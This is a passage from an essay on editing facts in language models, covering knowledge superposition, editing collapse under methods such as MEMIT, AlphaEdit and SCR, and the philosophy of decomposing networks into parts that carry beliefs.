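Hu and colleagues measured p for every pair among 128 facts in 11 language models. Most values were close to zero, and the share close to zero was generally higher in larger models, but every layer had some exceptions. For Vladimir Mayakovsky and Vladimir Bukovsky, p was above 0.95 in the first layer of four models. Editing such a model to give French as Mayakovsky's native language also makes it give French as Bukovsky's.

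Despite its name, "knowledge superposition" measures activations, since the keys are activations. C⁻¹ rescales the keys, so the result is not simply their overlap. If C is computed from exactly the stored keys and none of them is a weighted sum of the others, then p is zero for every pair, however much the keys overlap. If there are more keys than dimensions, some values of p must be nonzero. So if each key counts as a feature, knowledge superposition is closely related to activation superposition.

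Hu and colleagues conclude that superposition is the fundamental reason for failure after many edits, and that editing without side effects is possible only without superposition. This holds for their type of edit when side effects are judged by the matrix's own output, but not for networks in general. The six-feature network is a counterexample, since its biases and ReLUs remove such side effects when one feature appears at a time.

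### Editing in 2026

Newer results also count against overlap as a complete explanation. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, compared adding facts one at a time with solving for all of them together. On LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, MEMIT failed by 2,000 successive edits, as did AlphaEdit, which confines changes to directions the model's original keys hardly use. Solving for all the edits together still worked for 10,000 edits.

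Liu and colleagues then derived a method that adds facts one at a time and gives the same weights as the joint solution. They proved that the weights can grow in proportion to the number of edits under methods that ignore earlier edits. The bound on the weights grows logarithmically for methods that protect earlier edits and is constant for the new method. The weights match the joint solution exactly only for edits to one layer, or to several layers with independent targets. Joint editing leaves the overlap between keys in place, so overlap alone cannot explain why the older methods collapsed so early.

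The new method keeps the model working but does not separate its facts from one another. In Qwen3-8B, after 10,000 edits from a standard set of false facts, 91.3% of the edited prompts produced the new answer, but only 49.0% of paraphrases did. The score for leaving unrelated answers unchanged fell from 11.3 after 1,000 edits to 8.8 after 10,000. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 72.5% to 70.5%, so a general test can miss damage to particular facts.

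Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, used a stricter test, in which the edited model writes a full answer and another model judges its meaning. They also scored portability, which measures whether an edit carries over to consequences such as reversed relations. These are some of their scores, out of 100, for successive edits to a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B:

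| Method | New answer | Paraphrases | Unrelated facts | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No editing | 3.0 | 3.0 | 15.5 | 4.4 |
| ROME | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 46.0 | 35.0 | 8.0 | 7.6 |
| SCR | 90.0 | 90.0 | 15.5 | 45.3 |

SCR does not change the weights and instead retrieves the new facts as text when needed. It shows that the model can use the facts, but not that its weights can store them separately. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026) excludes such methods from its comparison of editors because they store edits outside the model's parameters.

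The last column is the most relevant to belief, because beliefs are supposed to combine with other beliefs, as Clouseau's do. AlphaEdit often changed the answer but had little effect on what follows from it. Ren and colleagues also found that an edited reasoning model could begin with the new answer and then reason back to outdated knowledge, so the old fact was evidently still available somewhere in the model.

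There is no agreed explanation for the damage. Ren and colleagues propose, as a hypothesis to test, that edits move a layer's activations in directions where they normally vary very little, so even a small edit can take them far outside their usual range. They found that larger relative shifts went with less reliable edits for ROME and MEMIT, but found no significant relationship for AlphaEdit. In *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) associate general abilities with the directions in which the original weight matrices act most strongly, and report that protecting these directions helps preserve the model through as many as 20,000 edits. The two accounts may be compatible, since one concerns activations and the other weights. Neither requires a layer to represent more features than it has dimensions.

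### Two ways to take a network apart

In *Discovering Complexity* (1993), the philosophers William Bechtel and Robert Richardson describe how scientists explain a mechanism by decomposition and localization. Decomposition divides what a system does into simpler operations, and localization assigns each operation to a part that performs it. The strategy can fail if the parts depend on one another too heavily.

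The strategy can succeed with a network's units but fail with its weights, as in the fruit memory, or the reverse, as in the six-feature network. ROME combines the two approaches by using activations to localize a fact and then changing weights. Hase and colleagues show that the localization has little to do with whether the weight change succeeds.

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that interpretability researchers too often assume a network has one correct set of parts. Biologists explain organisms through organs, cells or molecules, depending on what they want to know, and none of these levels is the only real one. Sparse autoencoders likewise divide the same activations into coarser or finer features depending on their settings. Williams and colleagues would judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding,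 prediction and intervention.

They also distinguish a representation's vehicle, the internal state that carries information, from its content, what that state is about. Researchers use "feature" for both. In these terms, the eliminativist argument is that the content "dogs have fur" has no lasting vehicle of its own.

The fruit memory shows how one set of weights can have two useful decompositions. Its weights are the sum of a cherry term and a walnut term, but they are also the sum of two rules:

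- Round, small things are edible and not spicy.
- Red, smooth things are juicy and not crunchy.

As a formula, this is

M = ½(1, 0, −1, 0)ᵀ(1, 0, 1, 0) + ½(0, 1, 0, −1)ᵀ(0, 1, 0, 1)

Each rule uses four of the eight nonzero weights, and the two rules have no weights in common. The memory's storage is therefore shared if the stored items are fruits, but separable if they are rules. Deleting the walnut requires the fruit terms, though the rules may be easier to use for predicting the response to a new fruit.

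The answer depends on which decomposition one chooses, but it is not arbitrary, because each decomposition gives a testable prediction about what removing a part will do. The dependence also means that a proposition that can't be found in Network A's individual weights may still have a discrete vehicle, such as a term in a sum that uses every weight.

Parameter components are the best current candidates for such vehicles in language models. They last as long as the weights, many have an interpretable role, and a component can be idle on one input and active on another. The examples found so far are mechanisms, such as detecting "it" before a linking verb, rather than propositions, such as "Dogs have fur". To answer Ramsey and colleagues on their own terms, researchers would have to find a component whose removal eliminates one proposition and the inferences that depend on it but leaves the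 model's other knowledge intact. Such a finding would apply to human belief only if the network were also a good model of human memory.
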